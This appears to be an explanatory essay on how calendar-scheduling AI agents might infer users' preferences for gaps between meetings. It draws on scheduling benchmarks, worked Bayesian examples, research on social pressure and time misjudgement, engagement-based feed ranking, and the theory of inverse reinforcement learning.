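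One reason was that an acceptable schedule was usually among the first three on the list, which left little for learning to improve. Berry and colleagues also suspected that people took the first schedule they found acceptable instead of comparing them all. If so, users had not necessarily rejected the nine schedules they passed over. A user who took a packed morning from the top of the list may never have looked at the spaced one further down. An agent that treated this choice as a comparison between the two would then learn a preference the user had not expressed.

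PTIME was part of CALO, a large project to build an office assistant that learns, and CALO's yearly tests mainly measured that learning. Evaluators compared the system's answers with and without what it had learned during a week of use. On some questions, the system had to rank possible meeting times, and a ranking with no correlation to the correct one still earned two points out of four. A score of two on such a question could therefore mean that the system had learned nothing about the user.

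Yorke-Smith (2018) concludes in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* that these tests did too little to assess whether PTIME was useful and easy to use. The experiments simulated a period of real life in a controlled setting. He argues that researchers need to study a system in actual use when the setting cannot reproduce what affects people's behaviour. This applies to breathing room, because someone choosing between two mornings in a test will not have to sit through the four calls, so the choice may not reflect how tired they would be by 11:00.

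*Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) describes a practical obstacle to testing PTIME in real use. Judging its learning required enough data from users, but the system they would use to produce that data was not yet fully working. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) reports an evaluation of how useful people perceived the system to be. Perceived usefulness is reasonable to measure, but it cannot settle whether PTIME had learned what its users valued. Yorke-Smith's list includes the warning that judging one component by the performance of the whole system can mislead.

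### Can language models supply the missing feature?

PTIME's designers had to choose the criteria before anyone used the system, but a language model can propose new ones afterwards. Given a few weeks of a user's calendar, it could suggest that the user seems to leave time after long meetings or before calls with clients, even if no designer had thought of either. It can then write code to measure the proposed criterion, as MeetMate does when a user asks for a break. The list of criteria no longer has to be complete at the start, which removes much of PTIME's limitation.

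After proposing a feature, the agent has to find out whether it matters to this user. It can count the gaps in every option the user had in the past, fit a weight for them, and check whether the new model predicts decisions left out of the fitting. This check is important because language models can produce an almost unlimited number of plausible features. Suppose a model proposes 100 yes-or-no features unrelated to the user's choices, and the agent tests each against five mornings. A feature with even odds of matching each choice will match all five with probability 1/32, so about three of the 100 will seem to explain the choices perfectly. With 20 mornings, the chance that any of the 100 matches every choice is about one in 10,000.

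Some features need information that the agent does not have. A language model can suggest that the user wants a rest after tiring meetings, but a calendar does not record which meetings were tiring. The agent might guess from the title or the number of people invited, but a wrong guess could distort its estimate of the user's preference. If it assumed that large meetings were more tiring, a user who finds small ones harder would get breaks in the wrong places.

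Language models can also make their answers worse by trying to personalise them. *Personalized Reasoning* (2025) tested 21 models on ten tasks in which the best explanation depended on the user's expertise and preferences. In 29% of cases, a simple attempt to personalise the answer matched the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. The tasks did not involve calendars, so the figure does not show how often an agent would misplace a gap, but it suggests that an agent should compare its personalised schedule with a plain default before assuming that the personalised one is better.

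### A year of simulated conflicts

In January 2026, Li and colleagues introduced CalConflictBench, a simulated year of clashing calendar invitations. They interviewed people in research laboratories and technology companies, studied anonymized real calendars, and wrote down typical meetings and priorities for each role. From these they generated a year of events for ten users, added clashing invitations, and had human annotators check the results. Each user has hidden principles, such as giving weight to deadlines or to managing people, that determine the one correct choice in each conflict.

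An agent makes 104 decisions for each user. For each decision, it sees the clashing events, the organisation chart and some earlier decisions, then ranks the events and accepts one. With five events in each conflict, picking at random would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong in 35% of decisions, so it could clearly infer a good deal about which events mattered. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so its error rate is a poor guide to how well the best current agents would do.

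GPT-5's error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the simulated year than in the first, a drop of three or four percentage points. Several smaller models got slightly worse. Much of what the models got right may therefore have come from general knowledge of what a chief executive or a doctoral student is likely to prioritize, with little learned about the particular person.

This is partly because an agent saw at most the 20 most recent decisions, so by the middle of the year it had no more evidence than it had after a few weeks. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's error rate was already 39% over the first 25 decisions, when it could still see most of the history. Li and colleagues also varied how much history a smaller model received and found no consistent benefit from providing more.

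PEARL is an agent with a memory that it was trained to use. The memory holds up to ten strategies in plain language, each no longer than 350 characters, and the agent can revise them before every decision. For example, an entry could record that the user prioritizes experiments over routine meetings. The base model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The comparison separates the effect of the memory from that of the training.

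| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wrong decisions | Fall in error rate from first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, no extra training | 45% | none (3% rise) |
| Memory, no extra training | 41% | 5% |
| No memory, trained on correct decisions | 27% | 33% |
| PEARL: memory and reinforcement learning | 12% | 76% |

Giving the model a memory made little difference until it had learned what was worth recording. PEARL's training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. The model earned reward for accepting the right event and for ranking it near the top. It also earned some for consulting or updating its memory, and this reward was largest at the start of a sequence of decisions and fell to zero by the end. The change was meant to make the agent use early decisions to learn about the user and later ones to apply what it had learned. Training used sequences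 of 20 decisions, and the benefit carried over to the full 104.

PEARL's result is good evidence that a small model can learn to improve over a long series of choices by one simulated person. It is less certain how well this would work for a real person, because the training and test calendars came from the same generator. Simulated users in a given role share priorities that the researchers wrote in advance, so a model trained on enough of them could learn which priorities to expect. This probably explains much of the improvement in the version trained without a memory. Real users may have priorities that the generator didn't include.

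The rule that an agent must accept exactly one event in every conflict is another obstacle to learning about breathing room. The meeting templates allow a constraint such as "avoid back-to-back", but an agent could at most act on it by favouring a shorter event. In one of the paper's examples, a doctoral student has five overlapping invitations, and the correct choice is an eight-minute equipment check, because missing it could spoil the student's experiments. A seven-minute meeting about a data script counts as a wrong choice, although it would take slightly less of the student's time.

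Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out fatigue, stress and not being in the mood for meetings. To test whether an agent can learn about breathing room, a benchmark would have to let it decline every invitation or move one to a later time. It would also need users who differ in whether they want gaps but are otherwise alike, so that the agent could not infer this preference from their job titles. For the four meetings, the benchmark could simulate two managers with identical invitations, one who keeps moving the 9:30 call to 9:45 and one who leaves it at 9:30.

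## Why can a full calendar mislead the agent?

A user receives ten invitations to meetings that would each start right after another, and accepts eight. An agent could easily conclude that this user is happy with back-to-back meetings. Suppose the agent considers only two kinds of user. One likes packed days and accepts such an invitation with probability 0.8. The other values slack and accepts with probability 0.3. Before seeing any decisions, the agent considers the two equally likely.

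A user who likes packed days is 0.8/0.3 times as likely to accept as one who values slack, so the eight acceptances multiply the odds that the user likes packed days by (0.8/0.3)⁸, or about 2,557. A user who values slack is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely to refuse, so the two refusals divide those odds by 3.5² = 12.25. The final odds are about 209 to 1, so the agent is 99.5% sure that the user likes packed days.

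Now suppose the calendar is the same, but the eight accepted invitations came from the user's boss, and both kinds of user accept those equally often. The acceptances then don't change the odds. Only the two refusals were free choices, and they make the odds 12.25 to 1 that the user values slack, a probability of 92%.

The conclusion doesn't require both kinds of user to accept equally often. If the user who likes packed days accepts 95% of the superior's invitations and the one who values slack accepts 85%, the probability that this user values slack is still 83%. The agent also doesn't have to be sure that the user was under pressure. The table shows the results when the agent allows only some chance that nobody in the user's position refuses this superior.

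| Chance the agent gives to "nobody refuses this superior" | Probability that the user values slack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 100% | 92% |

A small doubt about whether the user could refuse has a large effect because a user who could not refuse would certainly accept all eight invitations. Even a user who likes packed days would accept all eight only 17% of the time if free to refuse.

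### Acceptances that people would rather not give

People often accept meetings they don't want. *Stuck in another pointless meeting* (Taylor, 2022) describes a survey of 632 workers in 20 industries by Steven Rogelberg, a professor of organisational science, and the software firm Otter.ai. Advisory Board (2022) reports that employees accepted about 83% of their invitations and declined 14%, but wanted to decline 31%. Even if that 31% included every meeting they declined or left unanswered, they didn't want at least one in six of the meetings they accepted.

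More than half of respondents (53%) felt obliged to attend meetings where nobody needed them. According to HR Dive, lower-level employees were more likely than senior executives to feel this way, and most respondents said their manager had never talked to them about declining meetings.

These figures are people's own estimates of what they do, and they cover every reason for wanting to skip a meeting. Someone may want to decline a pointless call on an otherwise empty day, so the 31% does not measure how often people want a gap.

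People find it hard to refuse their equals as well as their superiors, so an agent can't solve the problem just by ignoring invitations from superiors. West Virginia University's *Rather stay home than go out* (2024) reports that 77% of participants in one researcher's work had accepted an unwanted social invitation because they worried about the effects of declining. The researcher found that people overestimate those effects, but even a mistaken worry can lead someone to accept.

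Refusals can also mislead the agent, because a user who declines a meeting only because they are already booked has expressed no view about gaps. NDTV's *Unnecessary meetings are 100 million mistake* cites Microsoft data in which declined meetings rose by 84% in a year, and attributes the rise mainly to a 46% increase in overlapping meetings. If the user in the example declined the two invitations because they were already booked, and the other eight came from a superior, then all ten decisions leave the agent at even odds.

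### Options the user never had

The agent that was 99.5% sure had the wrong choice set, because it assumed the user could have declined all ten invitations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

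Freedman and colleagues tested which errors do the most harm by simulating a person who chose a route across a grid with patches of lava. A robot saw the chosen route and used the Boltzmann rule to infer how much the person minded lava and long routes, but its list of the routes available to the person was wrong. The robot then chose its own route. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse that route was, by the person's real preferences, than the one the robot would have chosen if it had started with the right list. On this scale, reaching the goal was worth 2.

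| Did the person have the best option? | How the robot's list differed from the real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It left out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | It included options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | It included options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

When the person could choose the best option, errors in the list did almost no harm on average. In individual runs the robot still did better or worse than it would have with the right list, but the differences cancelled out. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would choose the same option from either list and each mix-up is as likely as its reverse. An agent with one user can't rely on this, because if it always overlooks the same kind of pressure, its errors won't cancel out.

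The severe errors occurred when the robot wrongly believed the person could choose the best option and also overlooked some of the options they had. The person's choice could then be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot would infer the opposite of what the person wanted. A few cases with very high regret account for most of the average regret of 2.06. The largest regret was 24.7, while the median was zero for every kind of error. Each average comes from only 24 simulated cases, so the ranking of the errors is more informative than their exact sizes.

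The superior's invitations can produce the same reversal. A user who values slack would prefer to decline them but can't. Because the agent's list contains both "accept" and "decline", the agent takes each acceptance as evidence against the user's actual preference for slack.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards giving the robot a long list of options. If the list includes everything the person could have done, and the person had at least two options, then it will contain something worse than what they chose. The robot can learn something true by comparing the choice with that worse option. But a long list doesn't give this protection when the user can't refuse an invitation, because accepting was their only option and the agent may have added only better ones to the list. Their other suggestion, that the robot should check with the person which options they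 had, would still work.

An agent can sometimes notice that its list of the user's options is too short. If it assumes that the user never meets after 17:00 and the user then books a call for 18:00, it has seen a choice that it thought was impossible. It gets no such warning when the list includes an option that the user never had.

### Allowing for rank and crowding

An agent can try to correct for these pressures if it knows where they come from. In *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences*, Jean Oh and Stephen Smith did this in 2005 for an agent that learned which times of day its user preferred. The agent kept three tallies for each time of day:

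- When the user proposed a time for a meeting, the agent added 1 minus the fraction of the calendar that was already full. Someone with a crowded calendar may propose a time only because the better ones have gone.
- When the user refused a time that was free, the agent added a full 1 to the tally of refusals. It did not count refusals caused by a clash.
- When a meeting was confirmed, the agent applied the same discount for crowding and also recorded the rank of the person who had called it. Oh and Smith expected users to reveal their own preferences more truthfully when they negotiated with people of lower rank.

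The agent then smoothed the confirmed times across ranks, added them to the proposals and subtracted the refusals, with a weight for each tally.

Suppose an agent applied the same rule to back-to-back meetings and gave every tally equal weight. The user accepted eight of the ten invitations, each time with a calendar that was 80% full, and refused the other two. Each acceptance would count for 0.2, so the eight acceptances would add 1.6, while the two refusals would subtract 2. The total of −0.4 would suggest that the user mildly dislikes back-to-back meetings, even before any allowance for rank. Without the discount for crowding, the total would be +6.

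Oh and Smith tested the method in a simulated organisation of four people. They used the learned preferences to schedule a new series of meetings, then scored the chosen times by the user's true preferences, which ranged from −1 to 1. With 95% confidence, the score was within 0.04 of the score from scheduling with the true preferences. It was also significantly better than the score from random preferences.

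For this to work, the agent had to see the user's calendar at all times, every request and reply, and the time agreed for each meeting. It also had to know everyone's rank and the negotiating rule they all used, which favoured people of higher rank. The simulated people did follow that rule, so the agent's assumption about the effect of rank was correct from the start. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can remove a distortion it already understands.

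Today's agents can read the invitations and perhaps an organisation chart. But the chart won't show that a junior colleague is writing on behalf of an important client, or that one superior is happy to hear "no". If the agent discounts every invitation from a superior, it may fail to notice that the user enjoys those meetings and likes having them close together.

The discount for crowding has a further problem when the agent is learning about breathing room, because a full calendar may be the result of a preference for packed days. When the agent is learning whether someone prefers mornings to afternoons, a full calendar mainly limits which times are free. For someone who likes packed days, the rule would discount the acceptances that revealed this preference but count each refusal in full, so it would tend to exaggerate how much people want slack. Oh and Smith left the preference for back-to-back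 meetings to future work, since with that preference the appeal of a time depends on what else is on the calendar.

### Meetings in an emptier future

Users may also accept a meeting freely and still misjudge how much spare time they will have that day. *When Do You Want It* (Lynch and Zauberman, 2006) summarises the pair's 2005 experiments, in which people on average expected to have more spare time in the future than today. They were less optimistic about money, so they were willing to give considerably more time to a worthwhile activity in a month than tomorrow, but not considerably more money. Participants who expected to have more money later, but not more time, showed the opposite pattern, which is good evidence that the expectation drives the difference.

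Lynch and Zauberman call the result the "Yes … Damn!" effect. People agree to something distant that they would refuse if they had to do it now, then find they are just as busy when the day comes. People seem to keep doing this despite experience. They are much worse at predicting their spare time than their spare money, and two distant days look equally free until the earlier one gets close.

In the example of the four half-hour meetings, the effect could produce a packed morning that nobody chose. Six weeks ahead, the user has only a 9:00 meeting and accepts another at 9:30, expecting the rest of the morning to stay free. The 10:00 and 10:30 meetings are added later. An agent that looks only at the final calendar sees that the user agreed to four meetings in a row, but not that the user was choosing between one meeting and two when accepting the 9:30 meeting.

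This can distort the agent's estimate of w, the value of one gap. Suppose a distant meeting is worth 0.3 hours of unbroken time to the user, before counting any gap it might remove. The user thinks the chance that it will remove a gap is 30%, but the real chance is 90%. If w = 0.5, the user expects to lose 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours and accepts. An agent that assumes the user knew the real chance would infer that 0.9w is less than 0.3, so w is below 0.33. But the acceptance shows only that 0.3w is less than 0.3, so w is below 1.

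People also think differently about distant events than about near ones. Lynch and Zauberman describe an experiment in which Israeli students chose between interesting assignments in English and duller ones in Hebrew, their native language. The students chose the easier Hebrew assignments when the work was due within a week and the more interesting English ones when it was due much later. Likewise, a user invited to a meeting next month may think about its purpose and notice only on the day that it leaves no time to rest.

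To allow for this, an agent could save a copy of the calendar as it stood at each acceptance and give more weight to decisions about the next few days. Those decisions can also mislead, because someone who wants a calmer life may still keep filling the current week. UCLA Anderson Review's *Not Now* reports that Meng Li and Sanford DeVoe asked 2,385 adults how they divided a typical week among work, family, personal time, sleep and other activities, and how they would divide one in the coming month and in the distant future. People of all ages, with and without children, put off a better balance. However, people can plan a balanced week five years away without giving up any work now, so the answers do not show how much work they would give up to have one.

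### Quick choices and considered ones

People sometimes make a choice on impulse even though they know what it will lead to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

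Kleinberg and colleagues build this conflict into a mathematical model of someone looking at posts or videos on an online platform. After each item, the person is still interested with probability q. Once they have lost interest, impulse can still carry them to another item, with probability p each time. Each item is worth v on average while the interest lasts and nothing afterwards. If the person could spend the time on something else worth 1, then:

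average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula describes the part of the session that the person wants, and the second describes the part they spend on impulse. When v = 2, sessions with the same number of items can have very different benefits.

| Interest q | Impulse p | Average number of items | Average net benefit |
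|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of items can't tell the last two rows apart. If it keeps choosing content that strengthens the impulse and changes nothing else, sessions get longer until the person stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions before that point always leave the person with zero net benefit. They also show that a stronger impulse is not always bad, because some content is both harder to put down and more valuable.

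Invitations also arrive one at a time, and tapping "accept" is easier than thinking about the whole morning. A user could separately accept four half-hour calls that they would have rejected as a set. The model doesn't show how common this is, because it is a theory of media use with no data on scheduling. It also assumes that the reflective judgement is the person's actual preference. An agent might try to favour considered decisions by giving more weight to slow replies, but a slow reply may only mean that the user missed the notification.

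### What a social network learned from its users' behaviour

Social media platforms have learned from behaviour on a far larger scale than any calendar agent. In early 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well this ranking matched what users said they wanted.

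The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

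Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards their authors' political opponents (by 0.24), whichever side the reader was on. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so their behaviour seemed to favour a feed whose political content they said they did not want.

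The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. This reduced anger, but it mostly removed tweets from the side the reader opposed and left hostility towards that side about as common as before. The users came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers looked at each feed only once, so they can't show how the effect develops.

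An agent can't infer anything about calendars from the sizes of these effects. Twitter's algorithm chose which posts people saw, while a scheduling agent mostly receives invitations that other people have written. People may have to accept a meeting because their manager called it, which isn't true of liking a tweet, and they probably don't accept many meetings out of anger. The pressures on a calendar may be weaker or stronger than those on a feed, and no comparable study has measured them.

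A good average can hide a failure in one category. Twitter's users were slightly happier overall with what the algorithm chose, but a designer who looked only at that figure would have missed its failure on political tweets. This seems relevant to scheduling, since a user might accept nearly everything an agent schedules and still dislike how it handles mornings full of calls.

A later study of the same network, now called X, suggests that some kinds of behaviour are better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts users had chosen to follow matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation for posts the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

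People's likes and reposts also fitted their stated values, but their replies fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers think this weighting may explain the mismatch, but they have not tested that directly.

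A meeting that the user organises may be the closest thing in a calendar to choosing whom to follow. Users who pick the time themselves are under less pressure to say yes and are more likely to have looked at the rest of the day. If someone accepts eight back-to-back invitations from other people but leaves a quarter of an hour before every meeting of their own, the agent should give more weight to the meetings they arranged. It would still need to check that the gaps weren't there only because colleagues were unavailable.

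## Can a better model of behaviour settle what the user values?

An agent can correct for rank, crowding or impulse if it already knows how they affect the user's choices. A more ambitious approach is to model in full how the user turns wants into actions, then work backwards from the calendar to the wants. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It always relies on a choice model, such as the Boltzmann rule, and a more accurate model usually helps. But an agent can't tell from the calendar alone which choice model is right, and two models that fit the calendar equally well can lead to opposite conclusions about what the user values.

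### Many goals fit the same choices

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced IRL in 2000. They already acknowledged in that paper that several goals can fit the same behaviour, even if the person always chooses the best option, as Skalse and Abate recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If a user always picks the spaced morning over the packed one, w could be 0.3, 0.5 or 2. A user who didn't care either way could also make these choices, since every option would be equally good to them.

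A user who sometimes picks the worse option reveals more, because how often they do so depends on how much worse it is. But it also depends on β, the measure of how reliably the user picks the better option. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between two slots that leave the same number of unbroken hours, and only one of them follows a gap. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing the slot after the gap is 1/(1 + exp(−βw)), where w is the value of the gap, so only the product βw matters. If w = 0.3 and β = 2, the probability is 0.65. Doubling w to 0.6 and halving β to 1 gives the same probability for every choice of this kind. The two estimates lead to different schedules on a day when each gap would take half an hour of unbroken time, because the gaps are worth that time only if w = 0.6.

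Choices between the packed and spaced mornings would distinguish these two estimates, because the gaps in the spaced morning reduce unbroken time. A user with w = 0.3 and β = 2 would choose the spaced morning 57% of the time, while one with w = 0.6 and β = 1 would choose it 74% of the time. If the second estimate also doubled the weight on unbroken hours, the probabilities would match again, but this would be harmless because the user would trade gaps for hours at the same rate under both.

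### Three explanations of a packed calendar

More varied choices reduce this kind of ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes another kind that remains however much the agent observes. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so an agent has to work out both how a person plans and what they want.

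Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat behaviour as the product of a utility function R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure that turns the person's wants into actions, including the person's biases and errors. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, they assume the agent already knows π perfectly. The agent then only has to split π into a planner and a utility function.

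Suppose a user always holds meetings back to back. At least three explanations fit.

| What the user wants | How the user turns it into actions | What the agent should schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Packed mornings | Chooses competently | Packed mornings |
| Spaced mornings | Always does the opposite of what they want | Spaced mornings |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule, such as taking the first free slot | Either |

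All three predict the same choices, past and future. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem extends to every utility function, because for any R, some planner turns it into π. Their proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Without some assumption about the planner, then, behaviour doesn't rule out any utility function.

An agent can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose a user who gets the wrong kind of morning loses the equivalent of an hour. If the agent always schedules packed mornings, or always spaced ones, the user may lose that hour every time. If it flips a coin, the user loses half an hour on average whichever kind they prefer, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which the agent's loss under some utility function is at least half the largest loss possible, whatever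 the agent does.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Most people would dismiss the user who always does the opposite of what they want as far-fetched. One way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue that this favours the wrong explanations:

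1. Applying a planner to its utility function produces the policy. A program that describes the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy. For a user who follows a fixed rule, the program needs only the policy and a utility of zero for everything. For a competent user, it can give a utility of 1 to whatever the user actually does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest number. Reversing both parts gives the user who always does the opposite.
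3. A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. The policy doesn't contain this information.

A one-line program, "take the first free slot", can produce the packed calendar. The user might actually like gaps, overestimate next month's spare time and find it hard to refuse a superior. A program that described how strong each tendency is would need many more lines to produce the same calendar. Choosing the simplest program can't even distinguish a realistic account from its exact opposite, since reversing both the user's wants and the planner that acts on them adds almost nothing to the length.

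The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to include the size of the effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

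### What the theorem leaves open

People infer each other's preferences every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They see their result as "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough for an agent to infer the rest from data.

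The argument about simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

The theorem also covers only what a person does, not how they decide. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might show which goal she had. An agent can ask its user for reasons, but the answer is also behaviour, so the agent has to assume that people usually mean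 what they say.

Few users, if any, always do the opposite of what they want. More realistically, a calendar agent might mistake a user who likes gaps but regularly fails to protect them for someone who enjoys packed days.

### Assuming that mistakes follow a pattern

An agent could look for particular kinds of mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply they discount. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. The model jointly estimates a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness from their choices.

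In one test, a fictional person walked to lunch three times, twice ending up at a doughnut shop and once taking a long way round to a vegetarian café. A model that doesn't allow for this kind of inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The person had no real preference to check these answers against, so the experiment tested only whether the model's inferences matched people's.

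The same pattern could occur in a calendar. Suppose a colleague asks for a free quarter-hour that the user had kept between two calls. Agreeing brings immediate relief worth 0.4 hours of unbroken time, but an hour later the user loses comfort worth 0.6 hours. If k = 1 per hour, that loss counts for only 0.3 when the colleague asks, so the user agrees. A day earlier, the relief would have counted for 0.4/25 = 0.016 and the loss for 0.6/26 = 0.023, so the user would have planned to refuse. An agent that assumed hyperbolic discounting would give more weight to the gaps the user had planned than to the few that survived. If the user had marked the quarter-hour as busy, the agent would treat that as strong evidence of what the user values, like the detour to the café.

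However, the "Yes … Damn!" effect requires the opposite correction, because people judge their spare time better when the day is close. An agent that assumed the wrong bias would trust the wrong half of the record. Even with the right list of biases, a few choices may fit several explanations. For example, the user may have agreed because they wrongly believed the colleague had no other free time.

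An agent might instead learn the user's pattern of mistakes from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the choice model and the goal in separate steps. But Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team had significant practical difficulties.

### Watching the same person under different constraints

A user's choices may reveal more when their circumstances change. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent can determine someone's utility function up to a constant if it observes them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a review of work in economics and machine learning, describes this proof.

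In a calendar, it is useful to compare cases where a gap takes up different amounts of unbroken time. A user who keeps gaps when each takes a quarter of an hour, but drops them when each takes half an hour, probably has a w between 0.25 and 0.5. If the packed mornings stop whenever a superior is on holiday, pressure is a better explanation than a liking for packed days. The agent can also rule out a fixed rule, such as always taking the first free slot. Suppose the only existing meeting runs from 14:00 to 14:30, and a new one could start at 9:00 or 14:30. A user who follows that rule would choose 9:00, while one who likes meetings close together would choose 14:30.

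Varying the constraints doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation. A user who always does the opposite of what they want will do so under any constraints, and a longer fixed rule can account for the choice of 14:30. The proof by Cao and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that people choose noisily but competently. Varied constraints are therefore very useful to an agent that can already assume its user is fairly competent, but they can't justify that assumption.

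### Assuming what people normally want

An agent could also start from assumptions about people in general, such as that they rarely work against their own interests for long, or that most get tired after hours of calls. These assumptions can determine what the agent concludes, however much data it collects. Suppose an agent starts out 80% confident that its user likes packed days and chooses competently, and 20% confident that the user wants gaps but gives in to every request. If packed mornings are equally likely under both explanations, the agent's confidence in each will still be 80% and 20% after it has seen 1,000 of them.

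Assuming that users are competent seems safer than assuming that they want rest. An agent that assumed they want rest would have imposed gaps on the MeetMate diary participant who liked two-hour blocks of meetings, whereas it is harder to think of a user who consistently arranges the opposite of what they want. But competence is a matter of degree, and a user who is good at choosing meeting times may still be bad at refusing invitations.

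### How much a wrong choice model matters

No choice model will be exactly right, so an agent needs to know how much an error in the model can distort the goal it infers. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this depends on what the agent is trying to learn. If it only needs to know which option is best, it can safely use the Boltzmann rule for anyone who picks the best option most often and occasionally picks each of the others. If it needs the correct ranking of everything the user could do, β is the only part of the choice model it can get wrong. An agent that assumes its user never makes mistakes can't tolerate any error in its model. A user who wants gaps but usually gives in to pressure doesn't meet even the easier condition, because the option they pick most often isn't the best one for them.

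The result about β differs from the earlier calculation, in which the best-fitting w fell from 0.71 to 0.40 when the assumed β rose from 1 to 3. There, the formula for U fixes the weight of an unbroken hour at 1, so the whole error in β falls on w. If the agent estimated both weights from varied choices, a wrong β would scale them up or down together and leave the trade-off between gaps and hours unchanged.

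Errors in other parts of the choice model matter more. One such part is the discount rate, which measures how much less the user cares about later outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between utility functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour identically. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, the agent can't guarantee that the distance between the utility function it learns and the user's is below 0.5, at which the two have almost nothing in common. The same is true if the agent is slightly wrong about the consequences of the user's actions.

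This can happen because large gains and losses at different times may cancel out. Suppose a utility function assigns a gap 10 units immediately and −10.1 units an hour later. If the user discounts by 1% an hour, the two amounts cancel and the gap doesn't affect their choices. An agent that assumed 2% would value the gap at about 0.1, and one that assumed no discounting would value it at −0.1. If both amounts were 100 times as large, the agents' errors would also be 100 times as large, but the user would behave the same.

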